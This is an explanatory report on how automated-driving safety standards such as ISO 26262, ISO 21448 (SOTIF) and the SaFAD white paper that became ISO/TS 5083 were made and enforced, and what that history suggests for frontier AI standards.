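# What automated-driving standards history predicts about frontier AI standards

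## How a safety standard is made and what gives it force

A safety standard is a published document setting out rules that a group of experts has agreed on for designing, testing or running something so that it does not hurt people. Between 2017 and 2025, carmakers, chip firms and their consortia wrote the first such documents for self-driving cars, and standards bodies adopted several of them. One white paper by eleven companies, *Safety First for Automated Driving* (SaFAD), became an ISO specification. Something similar may now be happening with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their developers publish their own safety policies while committees draft formal AI standards, some to support the EU's AI Act. The question is how much the driving record can predict about who will control those AI standards, how fast they will arrive, whether anyone can enforce them, and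 whether a developer that follows them will build safer systems.

### How a document moves through ISO

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Only countries vote in it, and a company's engineers take part at a lower level, as experts whom a national body appoints. The rules are in Part 1 of the Directives, which ISO shares with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two organizations rewrote Part 1 this year (ISO/IEC, 2026), and an ISO circular set 5 October 2026 as the new edition's effective date (ISO, 2026).

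Each subject belongs to a technical committee. A national body can join as a participating member, which must vote and contribute, or as an observer. The committee assigns each project to a working group, whose experts are supposed to act as individuals, not as delegates. Non-profit outside organisations, such as trade associations, can apply for liaison status. The fullest kind lets them propose new projects and supply experts who may lead the work, but it does not give them a vote.

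A standard starts with a proposal. The proposer should supply a first draft, or at least an outline, and must nominate a project leader. The participating members then vote, normally over 12 weeks. The project goes ahead if two thirds of those voting approve and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, promise to provide experts. A working group redrafts the text until its experts agree, and the committee sends the result to its members for comment.

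The chair must then judge whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". An objector has no veto, and the committee's leaders decide case by case which interests count as concerned.

Next, all of ISO's national bodies, including those not on the committee, have 12 weeks to vote on the enquiry draft. The draft passes if two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A "no" vote without technical comments does not count. If the draft needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise it usually goes to a final six-week vote with the same thresholds, during which nobody can change the technical content.

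Under the new rules, a project has 36 months to reach the final vote, with one possible extension of up to 12 months. If it misses the deadline, the central office cancels it. The committee has to review a first edition within five years of publication and confirm, revise or withdraw it. The driving documents went through the process under older editions of the rules. ISO's earlier outline of the process, for example, requires a simple majority to accept a project and allows two months for the final vote.

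### Four kinds of ISO document

Many ISO documents never become full International Standards. A committee can instead publish a lighter type of document, and the types differ in what requirements they may contain and in how many votes they need for approval.

| Document | Can it set requirements? | Vote needed to publish | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | No, it only informs | Simple majority of participating members voting | First review within five years |
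| Publicly available specification (PAS) | Yes | Simple majority of participating members voting | Six years at most, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical specification | Yes | Two thirds of participating members voting | First review within five years |
| International standard | Yes | Two thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | First review within five years |

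ISO publishes technical specifications on subjects that are still developing, for immediate use and to gather feedback. A committee can also opt for one when a draft international standard fails its vote. According to ISO's help page, a publicly available specification (PAS) reflects broader consensus than a technical specification, but the voting rules imply the opposite.

A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is the shortest route into ISO for a document written elsewhere. A committee may issue one when the market urgently needs it, and the text can be one that another organisation has already published. The committee chair alone can start the ballot, which lasts eight weeks. In October, ISO also replaced its older fast track with a single adoption process, which can turn an outside document into a full international standard if it fills a recognised gap. A consortium with a finished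 text and the right liaison status would therefore not have to draft a new one.

Several organisations besides ISO write standards. SAE International is an association of more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, according to ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). The IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) is a professional association with its own standards procedure, one of several that the AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* lists alongside ISO's. UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, is an American product-safety organisation whose UL 4600 is a leading standard for self-driving cars.

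### How a voluntary document comes to bind

None of these documents is binding on its own. SAE's rules describe the use of its documents as "entirely voluntary". Standards gain force in three main ways.

The most straightforward way for a standard to gain force is for a law to cite it. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, say this practice is widespread because it lets regulators borrow technical expertise instead of recreating it. Governments can also rely on a private document without making it law. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used SAE's levels of driving automation in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, as Truckinginfo's *SAE International clarifies levels of driving automation in new chart* reported. A World Trade Organization agreement also encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards where these exist,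 though Roberts and Ziosi note that its exceptions are broad and that countries diverge in practice.

The EU has a more elaborate arrangement. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a "harmonised standard", which turns the requirements of a particular law into technical specifications. If the Commission finds that the finished text meets the law's requirements, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that it counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless an authority proves otherwise. A manufacturer may comply in another way, but it must then show that its product meets those requirements. The people who draft the standard therefore have considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

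The remaining way a standard gains force is through courts, insurers and buyers, who may treat it as normal practice even where no law mentions it. In a negligence case, a court asks what a reasonably careful firm would have done, and a standard that the rest of the industry follows is an obvious guide. This matters a lot in the United States. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the federal regulator has only a limited, reactive power over recalls. Disputes over whether a car was safe enough can therefore reach a judge after somebody has been hurt. The judge may weigh the vehicle's danger against its usefulness, or ask what an ordinary consumer would have expected, but there is still little precedent for automated cars.

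An insurer can make compliance with a standard a condition of cover, and a large customer can refuse to buy from an uncertified supplier. Roberts and Ziosi describe sectors where a few dominant buyers have changed the behaviour of a whole supply chain in this way. They expect buyers to have less influence in AI, because companies in every sector use the same general-purpose models and buying power is therefore more diffuse.

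### Process standards and outcome requirements

A standard's requirements matter as much as who enforces them. A process standard lays down what work an organisation must do and document, while an outcome requirement sets a level of performance that the finished product must reach or a limit on the harm it may cause. In a restaurant kitchen, a rule that staff must write down the fridge temperature twice a day is a process standard, and a limit on the bacteria in the rice is an outcome requirement. An inspector would check the first by reading the records and the second by testing a sample of the rice.

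Good records and safe food don't always go together. A kitchen with immaculate records can still serve bad rice if the fridge thermometer is wrong or if someone fills in the log at the end of the week. It's also possible for a kitchen to pass on the day the inspector visits without having kept any records.

Formal standards can set rules "for activities or their results", according to the ISO/IEC definition used in NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024). NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, leans towards results because firms can then choose how to reach them. But it also warns that a standard written ahead of the underlying science can be unhelpful or even technically incoherent. Outcome requirements are especially prone to this problem because they need something to measure and an agreed way to measure it.

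Food inspectors have both a way to measure harm and a limit on how much is acceptable. With cars, crashes and injuries can be counted only after they happen, so D'Agostino and colleagues pair these counts with earlier warning signs such as hard braking, near misses and unplanned stops. Someone must also decide how much harm is too much. ISO defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk" without giving a number. A risk acceptance criterion would supply the limit by stating a level of risk below which a system counts as safe enough. Without one, a company can carry out every step of a process standard without establishing whether its car is safe.

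### Capture, and how to recognise it

When companies help write the rules for their own products, the obvious worry is capture, in which the companies a rule should bind control its content so that it serves their interests over the public's. People who suspect capture tend to point to one of three very different kinds of evidence: who sits on the committee, who drafts the standard, or what the text says.

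Committee membership is the weakest evidence of industry capture, because a committee full of industry staff shows only that capture could happen. Many of the people who understand automated driving work for companies that build it, and a committee without them would struggle to write anything useful. ISO's rule that experts act in a personal capacity offers some formal protection, but their employers still pay their salaries.

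Writing the first draft counts for more. Under ISO's rules, the party that proposes a standard can supply the first draft and nominate the project leader. The committee appoints the leader, taking the nomination into account, and the leader normally runs the working group's discussions of the project. Everyone else then has to argue for changes to an existing text. But people from outside industry sometimes lead the work. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November 2026 that Siddartha Khastgir, a University of Warwick professor, had co-led the work on that standard. And a company that writes the draft may make it strict, perhaps because it fears that a careless rival's crash would damage the whole industry.

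Only a text that favours its drafters at the public's expense is enough on its own to show capture. The signs might be a limit set exactly where the drafters' products already perform, a duty dropped between drafts, or a test that suits one firm's sensors. But a clause can be convenient for a company and also good for the public, so anyone claiming capture has to say what the public lost.

The text is also often the easiest of the three to examine, at least for a reader willing to pay for it. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public data on how standards are made. At many institutions, outsiders cannot find out who proposed a standard or helped draft it, which is partly why Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts.

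### The SAE levels, ADS and frontier AI

SAE's J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, according to how the person and the system divide the work. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task under set conditions, but the user must be ready to take over on request. Levels 4 and 5 don't require the user to be ready to take over (Inside Autonomous Vehicles, *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*). A Level 4 system still works only within set conditions, while a Level 5 system would work everywhere. Božović (2026) uses Waymo's cars as the current example of Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*.

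The levels of driving automation describe the role the designer intended for each party. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Because the levels don't measure how well anyone performs their role, a higher level isn't evidence that a car is safer.

SAE's J3016 is now also an ISO document. According to SAE International, a joint working group with representatives from nine countries revised it. ISO issued the text in August 2021 as a Publicly Available Specification, ISO/SAE PAS 22736, which differs from the SAE version only in number, name and minor editorial details. ISO/SAE have marked the PAS for revision, and it reaches the six-year limit for such documents in 2027.

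An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together can do the entire driving task on a sustained basis, at Levels 3 to 5. The term excludes cruise control and lane-centring, which do only part of the task, and emergency braking alone, which acts only for a moment.

Frontier AI has no such functional definition. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models, those able to pose severe risks to public safety, so it depends on what other models can do at the time. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are the familiar example. A model can leave the frontier without changing, because better ones appear, whereas a Level 4 car stays at Level 4. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional standards bodies should keep to well-established problems and leave detailed technical specifications at the leading edge to newer, faster institutions.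 Their case study was fairness in language models, which is very different from severe risks to public safety, but in both areas it is hard to write rules for technology that keeps changing.

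## The process standards carmakers already had: ISO 26262 and SOTIF, 2011 to 2022

The companies that wrote the first safety documents for self-driving cars already had a standard for the electronics in ordinary cars. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions in electronics such as airbag controllers and electronic brakes. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but are still dangerous, such as a camera that mistakes a road sign for a car. Both are process standards, and later documents for automated driving built on them, including UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083, which grew out of SaFAD.

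### From IEC 61508 to ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. It covers functional safety, which it defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into integrity levels by how often they may fail. A lower permitted failure rate means a higher level and more work for engineers. ISO 26262 also has levels, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the standard uses ready-made tables instead of explicit failure rates.

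Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes the procedure as a V. Engineers start at the top left by defining the function they want, without saying how they will build it. They list the ways it could malfunction and rate how dangerous each one is. For each serious hazard they set a safety goal, which they break down into requirements for the system and then for its hardware and software. After building the parts, they work up the right side, checking each stage against the requirements they wrote on the way down.

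### Rating a hazard: a car that brakes for no reason

The most useful public example is a study funded by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) applied the first phase of ISO 26262 to a typical brake system with anti-lock brakes and stability control. It identified nine vehicle-level hazards, including unintended deceleration.

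Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | No injuries | Light or moderate injuries | Severe injuries, survival probable | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | – |
| Exposure (E) | Almost never in this situation | Very low probability | Low probability | Medium probability | High probability |
| Controllability (C) | Controllable in general | Simple to control | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control | – |

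The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. ISO 26262 lists the results in a table, but Schildbach gives a shortcut, which is to add the ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. If the total is 6 or less, or if any rating is zero, the hazard needs only ordinary quality management.

Suppose a fault in the brake controller makes a car brake hard at 120 km/h with traffic close behind. The crash could kill someone, so severity is S3. Busy motorway driving is common, and engineers can give the top exposure rating, E4, to a situation that takes up more than a tenth of driving time. The driver can't release brakes that the controller is holding on, and the driver behind has very little time to react, so controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which makes the hazard an ASIL D, and no other combination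 of ratings does so. Becker and colleagues also rated unintended deceleration ASIL D.

A deadly hazard can get a lower level if the situation is rare. The same study considered a fault that makes the car swerve while the driver is braking hard at high speed to avoid something. Severity and controllability were again at their maximum, but drivers seldom make such manoeuvres, so exposure was only E2 and the result was ASIL B. The level also depends on the details of the malfunction. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some kinds of unwanted braking under ASIL D, others under C, and the failure of both rear lights under A.

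These ratings are less exact than they look. Becker and colleagues report that their analysts never agreed about unintended acceleration. For one scenario, at high speed in heavy traffic, one analyst thought a driver could normally control the car, while another thought it would be difficult or impossible. Since each point on a scale can move the ASIL by one level, an opinion about an average driver's reactions can determine how much safety work a company must do.

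### What each level demands

The safety goal for unintended braking was to prevent it under all operating conditions. Turning goals like that into something an engineer could build took a lot of analysis. Becker and colleagues wrote out 201 driving situations and identified 722 factors that could lead the controller or the driver to do something unsafe. They ended up with 198 functional safety requirements for the brake system in the concept phase alone, before anyone had designed a circuit or written any code.

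The ASIL then passes down from each goal to the requirements beneath it, and determines which methods the engineers should use. For software, ISO 26262 marks each method as highly recommended, recommended or neutral at each level. For example, among the methods for handling errors, graceful degradation, in which a system drops less important functions to protect the vital ones, is highly recommended at C and D, while running independent versions in parallel is highly recommended only at D. Engineers can sometimes lower the level for individual parts by using two sufficiently independent parts that do the same job.

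Each step produces a "work product", usually a document such as a hazard analysis, a set of requirements or a test report. A company must produce all of them or argue convincingly that any missing one isn't needed, according to *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020). The company uses them to build a safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

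### What compliance shows

An assessor with all these documents can check that the company looked for hazards, rated them, wrote requirements and tested against them. These checks are useful, but they don't measure how often the cars crash. According to Salay and Czarnecki's *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), the underlying principle is that if engineers develop software with enough rigour, the remaining risk will be acceptable. A company can comply without measuring that risk. Becker and colleagues write that compliance "does not mean that the system is risk-free", only that industry standards treat the remaining risk as acceptable.

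The failure rates in ISO 26262 apply to hardware. Schildbach gives the target for random hardware failures at ASIL D as 10 per billion hours of operation. Engineers calculate this figure from their design and the known reliability of its components, so it covers faults such as a broken transistor but not software bugs. As an exception, a company can justify using a part with a long history by showing a low enough rate of incidents in the field, but for new software the main evidence is the development process.

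Companies also have a legal reason to follow the process. Schildbach notes that some European countries, including Germany, excuse a manufacturer that could not have detected a defect given the state of technology at the time, and that experts look largely to ISO 26262 to establish what that state was. In the United States, a company strengthens its defence by showing that it matched or exceeded the industry's best practice. But in 2018 there was little or no case law involving the standard, so this was mostly an educated guess about what courts would do.

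### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262 works best for a system that engineers can describe completely and switch off safely, and a self-driving car meets neither condition. If the electronic part of a conventional brake fails, the car can disable it and leave the driver with the mechanical brake. A driverless car has to keep control of itself after a fault, at least until it has stopped somewhere safe.

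Removing the driver also weakens the rating system. Schildbach expects controllability to rise to C3 for almost every hazard because nobody can take over. Potentially fatal hazards would then differ only in their exposure rating. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) argue that controllability cannot apply directly at Levels 4 and 5. They would supplement it with measures of how reliably the car can switch to a backup system and how well other road users can predict its behavior.

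Machine learning causes a deeper problem. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, but a pedestrian detector can miss a pedestrian while all its hardware and software works as intended. The standard also calls for checking software against a complete specification. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Two legs, two arms and a standing posture would describe many people but exclude somebody in a wheelchair. Engineers train a detector on examples because they can't write down the full rule, but the examples are always incomplete and may include few of the rare situations that matter most for safety.

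IEC 61508 avoids the difficulty by recommending against artificial intelligence altogether, as Radlak and colleagues point out. Carmakers could hardly avoid AI, so they needed to know how much of ISO 26262 they could still use. In 2017, Salay and colleagues looked at 34 techniques for individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to machine learning at all. A rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a trained model.

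Salay and Czarnecki followed this with a more detailed assessment in 2018. They counted 83 software methods in the standard and considered two obstacles that machine learning creates. One is the missing specification. The other is that people can't read a neural network as they would read code, which rules out inspections and walk-throughs. They gave each verification or testing method a weight of 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, and then worked out how much of the total weight each obstacle would leave. Averaged over the four ASILs, the results were:

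| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has both problems at once. The table shows the effect of each problem separately, but a method has to work despite both, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would remain usable. Even fewer may be effective, because the scores measure whether engineers can apply a method, not whether it catches a learned system's mistakes.

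Test results are also harder to interpret for a trained detector. In ordinary software, a wrong answer on a known test case is a bug that engineers can fix. A detector nearly always gets some test images wrong, and retraining it to fix one error may introduce others. Salay and Czarnecki note that ISO 26262 treats every such failure as serious, whatever the ASIL.

They proposed adapting the process. Developers would first have to show that they needed machine learning. Conventional software can detect any obstacle within ten metres, for instance, but it can't decide which obstacle is a pedestrian. Where developers did need machine learning, they would specify as much of the behaviour as they could, for example by stating that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall, and set separate requirements for the training and test data. These changes are sensible, but they would still leave ISO 26262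 a process standard.

### SOTIF and the four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448 covers the hazards that ISO 26262 leaves out. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequacies in a system's specification or performance. ISO (2022) singles out machine learning as an area where such inadequacies matter. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using a Level 2 system.

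One of its examples is a car whose automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. To the driver behind, this looks the same as the brake fault described earlier, but no part is faulty. Engineers have to look for both the circumstances that fooled the system, which ISO calls a "triggering condition", and the system's inability to cope with them, which ISO calls a "performance insufficiency".

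SOTIF divides everything a car might encounter into four areas. The examples here are illustrations for the road-sign case:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers have tested ordinary signs and the car ignores them | Engineers know that the car brakes for a certain sign on a bend |
| **Unknown** | The car would ignore an unusual sign, but nobody has checked | The car would brake for a sign in low winter sun, and nobody has found out |

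The aim is to shrink both unsafe areas. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) explain in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* that finding a hazard moves it from unknown to known, and fixing it moves it from unsafe to safe.

Engineers begin by specifying the function and identifying what could go wrong. They set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, then search for triggering conditions and change the design where the car responds badly. They might improve a sensor, restrict where the function operates or have the car hand control back to the driver. They then use simulation and long drives on real roads to test known scenarios and search for unknown ones. If the remaining risk meets the criterion, they can recommend release. After release, they monitor the cars in use and return to an earlier step if they find a new hazard.

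The unknown unsafe area is the hardest to address because nobody can list what is in it. One approach is to add software that rejects images too different from the training data. Henriksson and colleagues tried three methods on four neural networks trained to recognise objects in small photographs. When set to catch 95% of images from one unfamiliar collection, the methods also rejected between 46% and 72% of the normal images. Results with other collections ranged from nearly perfect to useless. These weren't road scenes, but a system that rejected half of a car's normal camera images would be impractical.

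SOTIF comes closer than ISO 26262 to an outcome requirement because its acceptance criterion can be a number. ISO suggests deriving the number from traffic statistics, such as one accident per X kilometres. It also describes a validation target, the test result a company uses to argue that it has met the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during Y hours of driving. The standard itself prints the letters X and Y and leaves the company to choose the values. The criterion can also be qualitative, so two companies could both follow ISO 21448 and accept very different levels of risk.

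### Three and a half years from PAS to standard

SOTIF was first published in January 2019 as a 54-page publicly available specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. According to Radlak and colleagues, it addressed only automation Levels 1 and 2, where a person still watches the road. Companies developing driverless cars could borrow its method, but it did not yet cover their vehicles.

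National bodies voted on the draft of the full standard, which had grown to 169 pages, between 20 January and 14 April 2021. ISO published the final version in June 2022, extending the scope to all levels of driving automation and adding the clause on monitoring cars after release. The switch from PAS to full standard took about three and a half years, within the six-year limit. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

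Even the full version left gaps. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) found that car standards paid less attention than general AI standards to how a system depends on its data and changes over its life. They concluded that existing assurance methods could not meet the challenges of AI. ISO/PAS 8800 has since addressed AI in road vehicles directly.

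### Why a process may be the best evidence before release

Carmakers couldn't have replaced the paperwork with measurements of how often rare accidents happened, because getting those measurements before release would have taken too much driving. Suppose the acceptance criterion is one fatal crash per 100 million kilometres. If a car has exactly that crash rate, the chance that it drives *n* kilometres without a fatal crash is e^(−*n*/100,000,000). The chance falls to about 5% at 300 million kilometres, so a company would need roughly that much driving without a fatal crash to be 95% confident of meeting the criterion. A hundred test cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would take almost seven years to drive that far.

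Schildbach points out that, strictly speaking, the engineers also could not change the car during those seven years, because the earlier kilometres would then be evidence about a different system. Software doesn't wear out at random as hardware does. Its errors come from bad requirements and coding mistakes, and separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same errors, so a backup may fail together with the original. Engineers can't test every possible input either. Schildbach reports wide agreement that, for these reasons, the development process matters most for software quality and testing the finished product isn't enough.

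This is a good argument for requiring a process, and experience in aerospace and other industries supports it. It is weaker for machine learning, where engineers have much less experience of which processes produce safe results. The argument also applies only to rare events. If the limit were one false emergency braking per 10,000 kilometres, the same calculation would require about 30,000 kilometres without one, which a few test cars could cover in weeks. Neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF sets such a limit.

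## From an eleven-company white paper to an ISO specification, 2019 to 2025

In 2019, carmakers had ISO 26262 for electronic faults and an early version of SOTIF for driver assistance, but no international standard for a car that drives itself. Eleven companies tried to fill the gap on 2 July 2019 by publishing a white paper, *Safety First for Automated Driving* (SaFAD). ISO turned it into a technical report in December 2020 and replaced the report with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, in April 2025. The paper's outline is still recognisable in the 2025 text, but much of the paper's specific content is now an optional example.

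### Who wrote the white paper

The signatories were five carmakers (Audi, BMW, Daimler, Fiat Chrysler and Volkswagen), two parts suppliers (Aptiv and Continental), two chipmakers (Infineon and Intel), the Chinese technology company Baidu and the mapping company HERE. They began work in autumn 2018 and assigned 60 safety specialists to it, according to the group's slides, also titled *Safety First for Automated Driving* (2019).

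VentureBeat pointed out that Waymo, Cruise, Tesla, Zoox, Aurora, Nvidia, Pony.ai and Yandex had not signed. Waymo already had a commercial taxi service with more than 600 cars, and Cruise's prototypes had driven 450,000 autonomous miles in California the year before. A spokesperson for the group told VentureBeat that the paper was "equally open" to any company that asked to take part. That may well be true, and some of the absent firms may have preferred to keep their methods to themselves. Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Nvidia did not immediately reply to VentureBeat's questions. The paper came mostly from firms whose main business was human-driven cars. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) even explained the lack of an established state of the art by saying that automated driving systems did "not yet exist".

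In their joint press release, which Audi posted on its media site, the companies described the framework as "non-binding". The paper has a disclaimer that it sets no minimum or maximum standard. Each company kept the right to use whatever processes best suited its needs, and this reservation overrides any statement in the paper that seems to conflict with it.

### Twelve principles and the chain below them

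Wood and colleagues took their twelve principles mainly from public authorities and consumer bodies, including Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, American crash investigators and British insurers.

| Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Safe operation | The system copes when a safety-related part fails |
| Operational design domain | The system recognises the limits of the conditions it can handle |
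| Operator-initiated handover | Switching the system on or off takes a deliberate action |
| Security | The maker protects the system from attack |
| User responsibility | The user is fit to take over and knows which tasks remain theirs |
| Vehicle-initiated handover | Takeover requests are clear, and the car reduces the risk itself if nobody responds |
| Interdependency of operator and system | The safety evaluation includes automation's effects on the driver, even just after it switches off |
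| Safety assessment | The developer tests whether the system meets its safety goals |
| Data recording | The car records its status when an incident happens |
| Passive safety | The car protects occupants in new seating positions and new kinds of crash |
| Behaviour in traffic | The car is predictable to others and takes account of traffic rules |
| Safe layer | The system recognises when it cannot safely hand over, and minimises the risk |

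None of these principles contains a number. For instance, one requires a takeover request to leave a "sufficient time frame" but doesn't specify how many seconds that is.

Wood and colleagues derived thirteen capabilities from the principles. Seven of them, such as locating the car and predicting what other road users will do, belong to normal driving. The other six have to keep working at some level after a failure, until the car can safely switch the system off. Twenty elements, such as sensors, maps and motion control, provide the capabilities. The paper connects the main elements in a generic architecture, a diagram of how information passes between them, and then discusses how to test them.

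Suppose dirt covers a sensor on the Highway Pilot, one of the paper's four example systems, which operates at Level 3 and at up to 130 km/h. Under the principle of safe operation, the system must either compensate or give the driver enough time to take over. It therefore needs to be able to detect poor performance and react to it. Monitors detect the problem, and a component called the mode manager chooses the reaction. The architecture also has a second set of sensors and a second planner, so the car can keep driving with reduced capability. Depending on the situation, the car can ask the driver to take over, slow to 80 km/h or stop in its lane. If someone cleans the sensor, it can return to normal operation. Engineers test the monitors first on recorded data, then on a proving ground or public roads.

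An assessor can follow this chain in either direction to see which component and which test support a given principle. That's useful, but it shows only that the design has a part for each job. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that having all thirteen capabilities is necessary for safety but not sufficient. For example, the Highway Pilot's last resort is to stop in its lane. The paper calls this a "minimal risk condition", meaning one with a tolerable level of risk, but whether the risk is tolerable on a motorway depends a lot on the traffic behind.

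### The aim of a positive risk balance

The aim at the top of the chain is a positive risk balance, a phrase from a 2017 recommendation by the German ethics commission. It means that automated vehicles should cause less harm overall than human drivers do. The companies wanted their vehicles to avoid serious hazards, such as collisions, better than the average human driver in the same operating conditions. They accepted that a system might do slightly worse than a person in some rare situations, as long as it did better overall.

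Wood and colleagues used crash statistics to describe human performance. They gave an average of 300,000 km between crashes of any severity, based on German data. For fatal crashes the average was 228 million km in the United States and 661 million km on German motorways.

The eleven companies suggested driving "several million kilometers" on real roads to develop and validate the Highway Pilot. By the same calculation as in the earlier 100-million-kilometre example, about 900,000 km without any crash would show, with 95% confidence, that a system crashes no more than once per 300,000 km. To show that its system matches the fatal-crash rate on German motorways, a company would need to drive about 2 billion km without a fatal crash. The proposed driving could therefore show whether the car has too many minor collisions, but it would provide almost no direct evidence about deaths.

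Wood and colleagues knew this, and cited an estimate that road testing alone could take hundreds of billions of miles. They proposed filling the gap with simulation, tests of individual components, proving grounds and monitoring after release. Combining such different evidence into one statistical claim is hard, because simulations are only approximately accurate, and they admitted that they had only roughly outlined the methods. They wanted the next version to contain defined solutions, perhaps expressed as confidence levels. The press release was much bolder, promising developers a system of traceability that "proves" their vehicles to be "safer than the average driver", although nothing in the paper could prove that.

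### How the paper entered ISO

The group always meant the paper to become an international standard, and applied to ISO for a technical report on 4 September 2019, two months after publication. The companies appear to have supplied both the first draft and the project leader. Yoshida (2020) reported in the EE Times article *AV Come Together Right Now Over Safety* that Simon Fürst of BMW headed the committee. Jack Weast, an Intel engineer and one of the white paper's authors, told Yoshida that they would "clean it up, get rid of any color commentaries" and reformat the technical content as an ISO document.

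The companies' control over the first draft isn't enough to show capture, though a private group could hardly have more. A technical report cannot set requirements, so it contained no duties for the companies to weaken. The absent firms could also have asked to take part through their national standards bodies.

The slides for *Safety First for Automated Driving* recommend combining at least three sensor technologies, such as cameras, lidar and radar. This recommendation might suit some companies better than others, since a firm that wanted to rely on cameras alone would have had good reason to object. The main clauses of ISO/TS 5083 have no heading about sensors, so if the specification includes the recommendation, it is probably in an annex.

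In 2020, several people in the car industry told Yoshida that the planned document was too generic and high-level to help carmakers in the short term, and that a final standard would take years. Weast agreed that the scope was "pretty broad" but defended it as an umbrella covering how to define, develop and test a system from end to end. TTTech Auto, an Austrian supplier of safety software, launched its own initiative to work "one or two levels" further down, on a shared reference design. Weast was also chairing an IEEE group on a much narrower subject, the assumptions behind a car's driving decisions.

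The critics were right about the wait. The breadth is easy to explain, since eleven companies, several of them direct competitors, could jointly publish only what they would all endorse.

### The three texts compared

The technical report, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), followed the white paper closely. The opening sentences are nearly the same, except that the companies wrote that automated driving "can" reduce crashes and ISO wrote that it "may". The specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), has a new structure.

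| | SaFAD, July 2019 | ISO/TR 4804, December 2020 | ISO/TS 5083, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Non-binding white paper | Technical report, informs only | Technical specification with requirements |
| Length | 157 pages | 111 pages | 158 pages |
| Overall aim | Positive risk balance | Positive risk balance and avoidance of unreasonable risk | Absence of unreasonable risk; a risk balance is one example |
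| Safety principles | Twelve, in the introduction | In the main text and an annex | In the main text and an annex |
| Capabilities | Thirteen, in the main text | In the main text | Example solutions |
| Generic architecture | In the main text | In the main text | No heading; "elements defining the design" is an example |
| Safety case | Discussed as "safety argumentation" | Not a defined term | Defined, with a layered structure |
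| Machine learning | Appendix on deep neural networks | Annex on deep neural networks | Annex on AI safety |

The report kept the white paper's five testing challenges, its sections on capabilities and minimal risk conditions in the same order, and its section on monitoring cars after release. It dropped the section on national laws and the concluding outlook. It added a list of proposed standards and included cybersecurity in its title.

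The specification changed more, including some important definitions. Wood and colleagues had stretched "minimal risk condition" to cover driving on slowly or handing over to the driver. In ISO/TS 5083 it means a "stable, stopped condition", so a Highway Pilot that slows to 80 km/h has not reached one. The report defined a crash as an unplanned event causing an unrecoverable loss "due to unfavourable external conditions", with human error as the example. The specification counts as a crash any contact with another road user or object that is observable or measurably transfers energy. Outsiders could count crashes under the new definition without arguing about who or what caused them, so the change hardly favours the companies.

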